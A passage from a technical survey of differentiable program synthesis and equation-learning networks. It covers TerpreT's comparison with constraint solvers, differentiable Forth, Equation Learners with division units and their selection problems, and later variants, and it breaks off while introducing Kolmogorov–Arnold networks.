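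Sketch, a program-synthesis system, fills holes in a partial program. In one example, it must find a constant $h$ such that $h \cdot x = x + x + x$ for every $x$. Sketch finds a value that works for the inputs it has considered, then looks for an input on which that value fails, and repeats. If it starts with $x = 0$, then $h = 0$ works, but $x = 1$ rules it out. The next value, $h = 3$, works for every input.

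Gaunt and colleagues set three tasks on each of four machine models, which were a Turing machine, a circuit of logic gates, the assembly language and a "basic block" language in which a conditional jump follows every instruction. Each task came with 5 to 16 examples. Gradient descent had 2,400 runs on most tasks, from 120 training settings with 20 random starts each. The three other solvers each had one run of up to four hours per task. The table gives gradient descent's success rate with the best settings and the other solvers' times in seconds. A dash means the solver found no program.

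| Machine and task | Possible programs | Gradient descent | Integer programming | SMT | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine: invert bits | $10^4$ | 100% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Turing machine: prepend zero | $10^9$ | 100% | 17 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Turing machine: binary decrement | $10^9$ | 25% | 192 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Circuit: controlled shift | $10^{10}$ | – | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Circuit: full adder | $10^{13}$ | – | 38 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
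| Circuit: two-bit adder | $10^{22}$ | – | 13,077 | 174 | 355 |
| Basic block: array access | $10^{14}$ | 50% | 98 | 14 | 4.3 |
| Basic block: decrement array | $10^{19}$ | 5% | – | – | 559 |
| Basic block: linked list | $10^{33}$ | – | – | – | 5,493 |
| Assembly: array access | $10^{13}$ | 90% | 3.6 | 11 | 3.8 |
| Assembly: decrement array | $10^{20}$ | – | – | – | 69 |
| Assembly: linked list | $10^{29}$ | – | – | – | 17 |

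Sketch solved all twelve tasks, integer programming and the SMT solver eight each, and gradient descent six. In the binary decrement task, the Turing machine must subtract 1 from the binary number on its tape. Its program is a table of six entries with 27 options each, so there are about 387 million possible programs. With the best settings, 5 of 20 gradient descent runs found a solution, but across all settings only 2 per cent of runs did.

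Gradient descent solved one task that neither integer programming nor the SMT solver did, which was subtracting 1 from every element of an array in the basic-block language. But only one of its 2,400 runs succeeded. At the reported speed, those runs would take one machine about 45 days, whereas Sketch solved the task in nine minutes.

The choice of language also affected the search. The basic-block and assembly languages can express the same programs, but Sketch took an hour and a half to find the linked-list program in the basic-block language and 17 seconds in the assembly language. All the solvers failed on a thirteenth task, merging two sorted lists, even after 40 hours.

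These results measure how well each method finds a program that fits the examples. For the circuits, the examples cover every possible input, so any program that fits them is correct. For the other tasks, a wrong program may also fit the five examples, but a user can check it by reading the code or running it on new inputs.

### Why gradient descent gets stuck

To study the failures, Gaunt and colleagues constructed the parity chain, a problem that the other solvers handle easily. It consists of $K$ bits in a ring. The first bit is known to be 0, and the XOR of each pair of neighbours must be 0. Neighbours are therefore equal, so every bit must be 0.

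Now suppose that during training some bits have settled on 0 and others on 1, and that one undecided bit lies between a 0 and a 1. If it equals 1 with probability $\mu$, its XOR with the 0 has the required value with probability $1 - \mu$, and its XOR with the 1 with probability $\mu$. The product $\mu(1-\mu)$ is largest at $\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so gradient descent leaves the bit undecided. The ring can then contain an island of 1s with an undecided bit at each end:

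$$0,\; 0,\; \tfrac{1}{2},\; 1,\; 1,\; \tfrac{1}{2},\; 0,\; 0.$$

The gradient is zero for every bit. To reach the solution, the whole island would have to change to 0, but changing any of its 1s slightly makes the fit worse.

The number of such arrangements grows exponentially. Every second bit can be either 0 or 1, and each bit in between takes its neighbours' value if they agree and one half if they differ. This gives at least $2^{(K-1)/2}$ arrangements, which is 181 for 16 bits and more than $10^{19}$ for 128.

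Gaunt and colleagues call all of these points local optima, but their proof shows only that the gradient is zero, and some of the points are saddles. For example, the island 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 gives its four observations a joint probability of 0.0625, and moving gradually towards 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0 raises this to 0.0697. Points where every run of settled bits is at least two bits long are true local optima, because no small change raises the probability, and their number still grows exponentially.

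Gradient descent also ended up at such points in practice. The next table shows the share of runs that found the solution for each ring length. Gaunt and colleagues ran the plain version from 100 random starts per length. For the tuned version, they tried 100 settings with ten runs each and added gradient noise, a limit on gradient size and a reward for keeping probabilities spread out early in training.

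| Number of bits | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 53% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned, best setting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| Tuned, average of all settings | 84% | 42% | 21% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The 80 per cent at 64 bits is an anomaly. It comes from a single setting where the random starting point hardly mattered, so the successful runs followed almost the same path.

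The failure at 128 bits may be due to the relaxation rather than to gradients in general. *Solving the TerpreT problem* (Lu, 2020), a blog post with code, tests three alternatives. Gumbel-softmax sampling, which is supposed to discourage half-and-half mixtures, still left bits undecided. A straight-through estimator, which rounds every bit before computing the output, solved the 128-bit ring in about 2,000 training steps. A method that stores only definite bits, and flips one when a running average of its gradient passes a threshold, took about 100 steps for 128 bits and about 900 for 1,024. Lu tested only the parity chain, not the twelve tasks, and presents the result as a start.

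Gradient descent had similar trouble with the circuits. In one local optimum, an input to a NAND gate had half its weight on each of two wires. With five times as much training, only one of 2,400 runs solved the controlled shift, and three solved the full adder.

Adding spare gates and wires helped more. With the minimum of two gates and two wires, 36 per cent of runs found the NAND circuit, and with one more of each, 60 per cent did. The extra dimensions appear to turn some local optima into saddle points, which gradient descent can escape. Success on the full adder also rose with the number of spare gates and wires, whereas Sketch generally slowed down as the problem grew. The user can remove unneeded gates afterwards. Gaunt and colleagues suspect that redundancy also explains why Neural Random-Access Machines solved tasks that their own gradient method could not.

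The TerpreT paper concluded that gradient descent is the worse method when the only aim is to search for a program. Its main advantage is that a relaxed program can be trained as part of a larger network. The later systems keep this advantage and make the search easier.

### A program with gaps

In *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter*, Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) let a person write the parts of a program they know and leave gaps, each filled by a small neural network. The researchers chose Forth because it is a full programming language with a simple underlying machine. Most commands act on the top of a stack of values, and a second stack records where to return after a subroutine.

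The relaxed machine runs every command at every step and averages the results. If $\mathbf{S}_n$ is the state after $n$ steps, $\mathbf{w}_i$ the effect of command $i$, and $c_i$ the probability that the machine has reached it, then

$$\mathbf{S}_{n+1} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{w}_i(\mathbf{S}_n).$$

When the program has no gaps and all values are definite, the result is the same as in ordinary Forth. To save time, the system combines each branch-free sequence of commands into one step.

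In the sorting experiment, Bošnjak and colleagues wrote a bubble sort, which passes through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. They left out the rule for deciding when to swap and put a neural network in its place. The network receives the two numbers at the top of the stack and outputs weights for two commands, SWAP and one that does nothing. During training, the next state is a weighted average of the two results, so a weight of 0.8 on SWAP makes the swapped state count for four-fifths. In a harder version, the network must learn both when and how to rearrange three values.

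After training on lists of two or three digits, both versions sorted lists of 64 digits with 100 per cent accuracy. A standard network that translates one sequence into another reached at most 16 per cent. When the Forth programs were trained on lists of four digits, their accuracy at length 64 fell to 21 per cent for the easier version and 8 per cent for the harder one. Sorting longer lists takes more steps for the gradient to pass through, which probably explains the drop.

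The experiment requires someone who already knows most of the algorithm, much as Reed and de Freitas needed worked solutions, but only a small part of the program remains hidden. The network that decides on swaps takes only two digits as input, so a table of 100 cases would describe it completely, and the surrounding code is ordinary Forth. Bošnjak and colleagues also trained a Forth program together with an LSTM that read arithmetic problems in English, and reported the best accuracy at the time among systems trained end to end. A constraint solver would be hard to use there because the program's inputs come from a network that is still being trained.

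### A language that is easier to search

In *Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters* (2016), Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues, three of whom had worked on TerpreT, asked whether a better programming language would help gradient descent. They accepted that discrete search had performed better. They borrowed ideas from functional languages, in which programs build new values instead of overwriting old ones.

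Memory shows why this matters. Suppose a program has two instructions. The first either stores a 1 in the next free memory cell or does nothing, with equal probability, and the second does the same with a 2. A pointer to the next free cell starts at 1 and moves forward after each store. Averaging over the possibilities gives:

| | Possible values and probabilities |
|---|---|
| Pointer after both instructions | 1 (0.25), 2 (0.5), 3 (0.25) |
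| Contents of the first cell | empty (0.25), 1 (0.5), 2 (0.25) |

The first cell mixes the results of two instructions, and the mixing increases with every step. Feser and colleagues removed this mixing by giving each time step its own cell. The first cell then contains either a 1 or nothing, and the second either a 2 or nothing. The contents of each cell are still uncertain, but only because the instruction for that step is uncertain.

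Jumps cause the same problem, because uncertainty about which line comes next mixes the effects of many lines. The improved language therefore replaces jumps with if-then-else and a fixed loop over the elements of a list, so the current line is always certain. It can also supply common patterns. For example, a "fold" goes through a list and updates a running result, so to add up a list, training only has to find the update, which is to add the current element. Each instruction also writes to its own register, because many randomly initialised programs had overwritten their input before using it. A simple type system separates values such as integers and lists.

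Feser and colleagues report that each of these changes improved learning, and that the resulting programs were much more complex than those learnable in earlier differentiable languages. Programs learned from five examples generalised to new inputs, while a model with a neural controller did not. In exchange, the method can no longer find programs that don't fit the loop template. Fixing a template resembles what a Forth programmer does by hand, except that the template is the same for every task.

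### A language learned from examples

In all these systems, people define the instructions. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (April 2026) describes a model, the Neural Language Interpreter, that learns its own. An inductor guesses a program from examples, a search can then improve the guess, and an interpreter runs the program.

The inductor is a transformer that reads each input-output pair separately and produces one vector for every position in the program. For each position, it averages the vectors across pairs and converts the average into a probability distribution over a fixed vocabulary of tokens. One token means "skip", so programs can be shorter than the maximum length.

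The interpreter runs all the tokens with one small network, and its state starts as the input. At step $t$, the network combines the current state with the next token and produces a new distribution $\tilde{\pi}_t$ over possible outputs. The actual update is

$$\pi_t = z_{\text{skip}}\,\pi_{t-1} + (1 - z_{\text{skip}})\,\tilde{\pi}_t,$$

where $z_{\text{skip}}$ is the probability of the skip token at that position. If it is 1, nothing changes.

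In training, the inductor sees all but one of a task's pairs, and the interpreter must predict the missing output. A penalty on the expected number of different tokens encourages the model to reuse them. Without it, the model could give every task its own token.

For a new task, the inductor's guess is often wrong. The search starts from several random variations of it, runs them on the given examples, and uses gradients to adjust the vectors the tokens come from. The temperature falls during the search, so the choices become nearly discrete.

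Three tests used sequences of 20 items. In the first, the model trained on shifts by one to five places and had to perform shifts by six to ten. In the second, it trained on shifts by seven to nine places and had to perform shifts by one to three. In the third, it trained on single operations and had to apply two in a row. The table gives the accuracy on these unseen tasks.

| Test | Inductor's guess alone | Best of many sampled guesses | Gradient search |
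|---|---|---|---|
| Longer shifts | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Shorter shifts | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Two operations in a row | 17% | 23% | 91% |

Every version was perfect on tasks like those in training. In the third test, the strongest competitor, which searches for a single continuous vector instead of a list of tokens, reached 29 per cent.

Gradient search works much better here than in TerpreT, probably because the instructions developed together with a relaxed interpreter and the search starts from an informed guess. The choices also have to be close to discrete. The full model averaged 97 per cent on unseen tasks. Removing the discrete tokens, the step-by-step execution or just the Gumbel noise in the interpreter reduced this to between 1 and 5 per cent.

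A harder benchmark, DeepCoder, consists of short programs on lists of integers. One program sorts the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, adds 1 to each element, keeps those above 3 and returns their sum, 15. The Neural Language Interpreter was trained only on inputs and outputs, but it performed about as well as ExeDec, which trains on the correct programs. It did better than the single-vector method on longer programs and new combinations of operations, but worse when the operations came in a new order or had to do something new. The experiments don't include a constraint solver such as Sketch, so they don't settle TerpreT's comparison between gradient descent and constraint solvers.

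A person can read some of the learned programs. On the shift task, token 231 moves the sequence one place to the left and token 476 moves it two places. The model represents a shift by five as 231, 476, 476. For a shift by eight, which was not in the training data, the search found four copies of 231 and two of 476. A reader who knows what the two tokens do can check the program by adding up the shifts.

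This is weaker than reading TerpreT's code in two ways. First, a programmer defined INC to add 1, whereas people know what token 231 does only from the inputs they have tried it on. The network behind it could behave differently on an unusual sequence, just as the Neural GPU failed on long carries. Second, after the search, the interpreter uses the nearly discrete mixture without rounding it, because rounding could change the result. A small part of the computation may therefore come from tokens that the printed list omits.

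Shifts are also an easy case, because two tokens with fixed meanings are enough and a reader can guess what to look for. The language has no conditional branches, and its instructions cannot take arguments. A programmer would write "add $k$" once and supply the number, but this model needs a separate token or combination of tokens for each value of $k$, and a reader would have to decode them all.

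## Equation Learner networks

In an Equation Learner, people choose each unit's operation before training. One unit always computes a sine, another always multiplies, and training only sets the connections between them. The tokens of the Neural Language Interpreter, by contrast, get their meaning from training, so a reader has to find out what each one does. Martius and Lampert (2016, *Extrapolation and learning equations*) designed the network to extrapolate, for example when a robot arm temporarily moves outside the range in which engineers collected data.

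### Units with fixed functions

An ordinary network applies the same function, such as tanh, in all its hidden units. An Equation Learner mixes several. Each layer $l$ first computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs,

$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l)} y^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)},$$

where $y^{(0)}$ is the input $x$. It then applies $u$ functions of one sum and $v$ functions of two:

$$y^{(l)} = \big(f_1(z_1), \dots, f_u(z_u),\; g_1(z_{u+1}, z_{u+2}), \dots, g_v(z_{u+2v-1}, z_{u+2v})\big).$$

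Each $f_i$ is the identity, the sine, the cosine or the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Each $g_j$ multiplies its two inputs. The last layer computes only weighted sums.

When most weights are zero, the network is a short formula. Suppose a sine unit receives $2x_1 + 1$, a multiplication unit receives $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the last layer multiplies their outputs by 3 and −1 and adds the results. The network then computes $y = 3\sin(2x_1 + 1) - x_1 x_2$.

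Discretisation is easier in an Equation Learner network than in TerpreT. A weighted sum of two instructions is not a valid program, so TerpreT has to settle on one of them. An Equation Learner network can keep both a sine and a product, because their weighted sum is a valid formula, and the only rounding needed is to set small weights to zero.

The identity units pass values on unchanged, so a deep network can still represent a simple formula. Multiplying only two values at a time limits the degree of any polynomial to 2 after one hidden layer and 4 after two. Polynomials of high degree overfit easily, which makes them risky for extrapolation. Martius and Lampert left out logarithms and square roots because these accept only positive inputs, and division because it is undefined when the divisor is zero.

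### Three phases of training

Training minimises the squared error plus the sparsity penalty $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$ on all the weights, with a strength $\lambda$ that changes along the way. For the first quarter of training, $\lambda$ is zero, because a penalty applied from the start would drive many weights to zero and keep them there. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero at the same rate, however small the weight is, while the pull from the error depends on the other weights along the same path. If a signal passes through two weights and the second is 0.01, the error moves the first only a hundredth as strongly as it would if the second were 1. A weight that starts with the wrong sign may therefore never get past zero.

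For the next 70 per cent of training, $\lambda$ is positive and most connections disappear. The penalty also shrinks the weights that belong in the formula, so $\lambda$ returns to zero for the last 5 per cent. During this phase, every weight smaller than 0.001 stays fixed at zero, while the remaining weights can move to the values that fit the data best. Martius and Lampert found that the exact timing of the phases was not critical.

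### The pendulum

The simplest test was a pendulum with angle $x_1$ and angular velocity $x_2$. Its equations of motion are $\dot{x}_1 = x_2$ and $\dot{x}_2 = -g \sin x_1$, with $g = 9.81$. Martius and Lampert divided both by $g$, so the network had to learn $y_1 = x_2/g$ and $y_2 = -\sin x_1$. They drew 1,000 training points with both inputs between −2 and 2 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The near test set extended the range to ±3 and the far test set to ±4, and both excluded the training range.

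The next table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of the error. Support vector regression, a standard method, here built its predictions from bump-shaped functions centred on training points.

| Method | Training range | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation Learner | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Ordinary network | 0.014 | 0.150 | 0.364 |
| Support vector regression | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.18 |

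All three methods fit the training range about as well as the noise allows, so a test within that range would hardly distinguish them. Only the Equation Learner remains accurate outside that range. One trained network computed $y_1 = 0.103x_2$ and $y_2 = \sin(-x_1)$, which is correct except for a small error in the coefficient, which should be 1/9.81, or about 0.102. The training range helped because it covers more than half a period of the sine.

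Simulated robot arms with three to five joints gave similar results. After training on joint angles up to 90 degrees either way, the Equation Learner predicted positions for angles up to 180 degrees with errors between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.35 to 0.42 for an ordinary network.

### Wrong formulas that fit

On harder formulas, the network sometimes found an accurate approximation instead of the true formula. One target was

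$$y = \tfrac{1}{3}\big((1 + x_2)\sin(\pi x_1) + x_2 x_3 x_4\big).$$

In nine of ten runs, training ended in a local optimum that used $x_1$ times a cosine in place of the sine. The two are similar in the training range but soon diverge outside it, and the error on the far test set was 0.35. When Martius and Lampert removed the cosine from the operator set, the network found the right formula every time and the error fell to 0.011. A larger operator set can express more formulas, including more incorrect ones that closely fit the training data.

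Another target contained the product $x_2 \cos(2\pi x_1 + \pi/4)$, which should take two hidden layers. The selected network had only one and used a sum of two waves with $x_2$ inside them. Such sums can imitate a product because

$$\sin(\theta + c x_2) - \sin(\theta - c x_2) = 2\cos\theta\,\sin(c x_2),$$

and $\sin(c x_2)$ is close to $c x_2$ when $c x_2$ is small. Here the predictions stayed accurate even in the far test set, with an error of 0.026, although the formula was wrong. A low extrapolation error is therefore good evidence for a formula but not proof, because it depends on how far the test extends.

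The network fails when its units cannot express the true formula. The equations for a pendulum attached to a moving cart contain the divisor $\sin^2 x_2 + 1$. The Equation Learner had no division units, and its error on the far test set was 0.18, hardly better than an ordinary network's 0.195.

### Adding division

Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, added division units to the last layer. Division is difficult for gradient descent because $a/b$ and its derivatives grow without limit as $b$ approaches zero, and the output jumps from one extreme to the other when $b$ changes sign. Measured quantities don't become infinite, so Sahoo and colleagues argued that positive denominators are enough. Their unit computes

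$$h^\theta(a, b) = \begin{cases} a/b & \text{if } b > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is a small positive threshold. Below the threshold, the unit's output is constant and gives no gradient, so a penalty pushes the denominator upwards instead:

$$p^\theta(b) = \max(\theta - b,\, 0).$$

The threshold falls during training as $\theta(t) = 1/\sqrt{t + 1}$, where $t$ counts the passes through the data. It starts at 1 and reaches 0.1 after 99 passes and 0.01 after 9,999. At first, the network can divide only by fairly large numbers, which keeps the gradients small. By the end, the unit performs almost ordinary division for positive denominators.

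Consider the test formula

$$y = \frac{\sin(\pi x_1)}{x_2^2 + 1}.$$

One hidden layer and one division unit are enough to represent it. In the hidden layer, a sine unit receives $\pi x_1$, and a multiplication unit receives $x_2$ twice and returns $x_2^2$. The last layer passes the sine on as the numerator $a$ and adds 1 to the square to get the denominator $b$. For two inputs, the steps are:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sine unit | Multiplication unit | $a$ | $b$ | Output |
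|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 5 | −0.2 |

The second input lies outside the training range of −1 to 1, but the formula is still exact. The finished network needs only five non-zero weights and one constant. Their values are not unique, because doubling both $a$ and $b$ gives the same output, so a reader may have to simplify the fraction.

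Suppose that early in training the denominator is $0.4x_2^2 - 0.2$. At $x_2 = 0.5$, it equals −0.1. With $\theta = 1$, the unit returns 0 and the penalty is 1.1. A small increase in the constant reduces the penalty by the same amount, so gradient descent moves the constant from −0.2 towards positive values. This happens without calculating a quotient with a denominator near zero.

A denominator can also be positive on all the training data and reach zero elsewhere, as $1.5 - x_2$ does at $x_2 = 1.5$. Every 50 passes, Sahoo and colleagues therefore ran a "penalty epoch" on random inputs from the whole range in which they wanted predictions. They had no correct outputs for these inputs, so they penalised the network only for small denominators and for outputs beyond ±10. Users of the method therefore need to know in advance where the network will have to extrapolate and roughly how large the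 outputs can be.

With 10,000 noisy training points, the network found the test formula in all ten runs, while Eureqa, the genetic-programming system, missed it in four out of five cases. The new version also succeeded every time on the formula where the 2016 version had failed nine times out of ten, and it found a formula with three nested layers in about half the runs. Eureqa did equally well on these last two formulas.

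### Swinging up a pole

Sahoo and colleagues then used learned equations to control a simulated cart with a pole hanging from it. The cart had to swing the pole up and balance it. They recorded 20 seconds of random pushes for training and 20 seconds of stronger pushes for choosing among the trained networks. The pole mostly stayed near the bottom, so the upright position was far outside the training data.

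At every time step, the controller used the learned equations to simulate 1,000 random sequences of pushes. It chose the sequence that brought the pole closest to standing still and upright with the cart near the centre, and applied only the first push before planning again. With these two recordings, the controller completed the task in most cases. An ordinary network trained on the same data made the pole swing around but came nowhere near balancing it.

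This is useful evidence because the controller would fail if the equations were badly wrong near the top. However, it tests the equations' predictions, not their form, and a controller that replans at every step can correct small errors.

### Why counting units misleads

In each experiment, Martius and Lampert trained many networks with different penalty strengths and numbers of layers, then had to choose one. They ranked the networks by error on held-out data from the training range and by number of active units, and chose the one with the smallest sum of squared ranks. The error alone is not enough, as the pendulum table shows. They counted units on the principle that the simplest formula that fits is probably the right one.

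This rule caused problems from the start. It selected the formula with two waves because that formula used five units, while the true formula needs at least six. For measured X-ray energies of the chemical elements, it always selected a simple square law without the smaller corrections that physicists expect for heavy elements, so Martius and Lampert selected the formula by error alone in that case.

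Ranks also exaggerate tiny differences. If ten networks have errors between 0.0100 and 0.0101, they still receive ranks from 1 to 10. Sahoo and colleagues therefore rescaled the error $\tilde{v}$ and the number of units $\tilde{s}$ to run from 0 to 1 across all the networks, and minimised

$$0.5\,\tilde{v}^2 + 0.5\,\tilde{s}^2.$$

Even this often failed on randomly generated formulas. Measuring the correct outputs at 40 points outside the training range, and choosing the network with the lowest combined error inside and outside that range, gave better results. On one random formula, this reduced the typical extrapolation error from 0.27 to 0.02. Once these points were available, selection worked best when it ignored the number of units.

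Sahoo and colleagues suspect that the number of units is a poor measure of simplicity because the same function can take several forms. For example,

$$\sin\!\left(x + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\right) = 0.924 \sin x + 0.383 \cos x$$

up to rounding. The right-hand side needs two units instead of one, but it is equally correct and training may find it more easily. A rule that counts units would reject it in favour of a wrong formula with one unit.

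The 40 points are easy to get when a scientist can take a few extra measurements, but they are unavailable when the range of interest is dangerous to measure or lies in the future. Sahoo and colleagues also tuned the selection rule on the same formulas they used to evaluate it, so its advantage may be somewhat smaller on new problems.

A network can also extrapolate well without giving a formula that is easy to interpret. In *Estimating Calabi-Yau Hypersurface and Triangulation Counts with Equation Learners*, Altman, Carifio and colleagues (2018) used the method on a counting problem from string theory, to estimate how many ways certain four-dimensional shapes can be divided into simple pieces. They could calculate the answer for only about 1 per cent of the shapes' 46 million distinct faces. When they held back the larger of these faces as a test, the network's predictions remained stable.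 But its quadratic formula had so many coefficients of similar importance that they found it difficult to interpret. They suggest that quadratic functions may have been a poor choice, or that no simple formula exists.

### A formula inside a larger network

Because gradients pass through an Equation Learner, it can be one part of a larger network. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, gave such a network two images of handwritten digits and trained it only on their sum. An ordinary image network, the encoder, turned each image into a single number $z$, and an Equation Learner combined the two numbers. It learned

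$$\hat{y} = -1.809 z_1 - 1.802 z_2 + 9.$$

The formula adds two digits that the encoder has put on a different scale. The encoder's output $z$ for a digit $d$ roughly follows $d = -1.788z + 4.519$, so a 5 becomes about −0.27 and an 8 about −1.95. Given these two values, the formula returns 13.0.

Kim and colleagues also trained the system only on pairs of digits with sums below 15. On new images with larger sums, it was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for a version that used an ordinary network instead of the Equation Learner. Both versions had seen every digit in training, so the difference came from the part that adds.

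The formula explains only that part, and the encoder remains an ordinary network. Kim and colleagues could interpret $z$ by plotting it against the digits, which they already knew. In a scientific problem, nobody may know what $z$ should represent. The sparsity penalty can also affect what $z$ represents. In a simulation of a mass on a spring, the encoder learned the square of the frequency rather than the frequency, because the equation of motion contains the square and using it directly makes the formula shorter.

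Kim and colleagues replaced the penalty $|w|$ with $\sqrt{|w|}$, which pushes small weights towards zero more strongly than large ones. The slope of $\sqrt{|w|}$ is 2.24 at a weight of 0.05 but only 0.29 at a weight of 3, whereas the slope of $|w|$ is 1 at both. Since the slope of the square root becomes infinite at zero, they smoothed the penalty for weights below 0.01. They also tried random gates that switch each connection on or off, with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. The table shows how many of 20 runs found the correct formula.

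| Formula | Square-root penalty | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| $xy$ | 80% | 100% |
| $x^2$ | 60% | 75% |
| $x^3$ | 30% | 5% |
| $\sin(2\pi x)$ | 45% | 85% |
| $x^2 + \sin(2\pi y)$ | 20% | 80% |
| $e^{-x^2}$ | 5% | 15% |

These are low rates for such short formulas. Kim and colleagues argue that one success is enough, because the correct formula can usually be identified by its far lower error outside the training range. This check again requires data from outside that range. They reduced the problem of local optima by including several copies of each unit, much as spare gates helped in TerpreT. They also say that gradient descent is not fundamentally faster than other ways of searching for formulas, and that its advantage is that it can be combined with other networks.

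Researchers still use the method this way. *Field Inversion Symbolic Regression with Embedded Equation Learner* (2026) trains an Equation Learner inside a simulation of turbulent flow, calculating gradients through the simulation, and obtains a formula that corrects the turbulence model. *Symbolic Density Estimators for Unnormalized Distributions* (2026) combines Equation Learners with other networks and uses the same smoothed square-root penalty.

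### Division by numbers of either sign

The division unit of 2018 cannot learn a formula whose denominator changes sign within the training range. Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026), in *Complex Equation Learner*, show why simply removing the restriction doesn't help. Suppose the data come from $1/x$ and the model is $1/(x + a)$, so that the correct value of $a$ is 0. Up to a constant factor, each data point contributes

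$$\frac{a}{x(x+a)^3}$$

to the gradient. At $a = 0.5$, a point at $x = 1$ contributes 0.148, which moves $a$ down towards the correct value. A point at $x = -0.25$ contributes −128, which pushes $a$ up. The contributions partly cancel or point the wrong way, so the gradient is no reliable guide.

Garmaev and colleagues let the weights be complex numbers during training. If $a$ has an imaginary part, $x + a$ is never zero for a real $x$, so $a$ can move around the value $-x$ instead of crossing it. A small penalty on the imaginary parts draws the weights back towards real numbers. Complex numbers also allow logarithms and square roots of negative inputs.

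They compared the methods on ten formulas with 128 training points each. For

$$y = \frac{0.53 - 2.94x}{2.32x + 1.80},$$

whose denominator is zero at $x = -0.78$, the mean squared error within the training range was about $10^{-7}$ for the complex version, $4 \times 10^{-5}$ for PySR and 1,300 for the 2018 version. Outside the range, PySR had the smallest error, and its formulas averaged 15 symbols compared with 27 for the complex version. The 2018 version also failed on a plain quadratic in this comparison, so its settings or the small amount of data may have contributed to its poor results.

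Sines remain difficult for a similar reason. When the model has the wrong frequency, its wave is too high at some points and too low at others, and the contributions of these points to the gradient cancel. Garmaev and colleagues report that training usually finds the right frequency only if the initial value is close to it.

### Better pruning and more flexible units

Another common criticism is that the learned formulas are too long. *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) attributes this to a lack of explicit limits on complexity. Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, remove connections gradually and retrain after each round. They choose which connections to remove by multiplying each weight by its unit's average output, rather than by weight size alone, because a small weight on a unit with large outputs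 can matter more than a large weight on a unit that is nearly always zero. They use the signed average, so a sine unit that is positive as often as negative could look unimportant.

Each round gives a shorter formula, and Jacobson and colleagues rank them by

$$S = \frac{N}{2}\log(\text{MSE}) + \lambda N_W,$$

where $N$ is the number of data points, MSE the mean squared error and $N_W$ the number of remaining connections. They call the count of connections a heuristic and do not name a single best formula. Instead, they give the user the whole list, with information about how much each term contributes. This is a more cautious answer to the selection problem than the automatic rules of 2016 and 2018.

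*SMILE* (Montazerin, Ortega and Srivastava, 2026) goes further towards exact formulas by rounding the coefficients after pruning. Its multiplication unit raises each input to a learned power. The powers 1 and −1 give a quotient, so division can occur in any layer, and the power ½ gives a square root. The paper reports the highest rate of exactly recovered formulas at the strongest noise level tested, with search times of minutes instead of hours.

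All these networks can still find only formulas that fit their units and layers, a limit that *ERBench* (2026) also points out. Gao, Yi and Sun (2026), in *MorphingNet*, relax the choice of function itself. In a simplified form, one of their units computes

$$J(z) = \frac{e^{(\alpha + i\omega)z} - 1}{\alpha + i\omega}.$$

This function is exponential when $\omega = 0$, and its real part is $\sin(\omega z)/\omega$ when $\alpha = 0$. When both parameters are nonzero, it oscillates with growing or fading amplitude. Training can therefore turn one kind of function into another by making small changes to $\alpha$ and $\omega$, whereas an Equation Learner has to remove one unit and strengthen another.

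The trained formulas are accurate but long, so a separate step replaces parts of them with familiar functions and checks that the error doesn't grow. In one case, a formula with 519 constants became $0.796\,e^{z_2}\sin z_1$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are weighted sums of a few inputs. This step recovered the true formula in 96 of 104 cases where its list included every function the formula needed. In 34 other cases, the list lacked a needed function, and the step returned only close approximations.

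Gao and colleagues do not promise extrapolation, which was the original purpose of the Equation Learner. If $f$ fits the data points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ exactly, then so does

$$f(x) + c\,(x - x_1)(x - x_2)\cdots(x - x_n)$$

for any $c$, and these functions can differ as much as one likes everywhere else. Data alone cannot decide between them. Martius and Lampert relied on a preference for short formulas made of functions that are common in physics, which works when the true law is of that kind.

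## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

An Equation Learner can find only formulas made of the functions built into its units. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a network that learns each function as a curve, which is named only after training. They called it a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, after the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold.

### Curves on the connections

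In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned function of one variable instead of multiplying by a weight, and the nodes only add. If $\phi_{j,i}$ is the function on the connection from node $i$ to node $j$, then node $j$ computes

$$y_j = \sum_i \phi_{j,i}(x_i).$$

Each of these functions has the form

$$\phi(x) = w_b\,b(x) + w_s \sum_m c_m B_m(x),$$

where $b$ is a fixed smooth function that makes training easier and the $B_m$ are fixed bumps called B-splines. Training sets $w_b$, $w_s$ and the $c_m$. The weighted bumps add up to a spline, which is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, usually cubic. Users can start with a few pieces, fit a finer spline to the learned curve and continue training from there.

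Each bump is non-zero only on a short stretch of the input range. Far outside the input range, all the bumps are zero and only the first term remains, so a KAN has little to extrapolate from until someone replaces its curves with named functions.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kolmogorov and Arnold proved that addition and continuous functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain. For $n$ inputs between 0 and 1,

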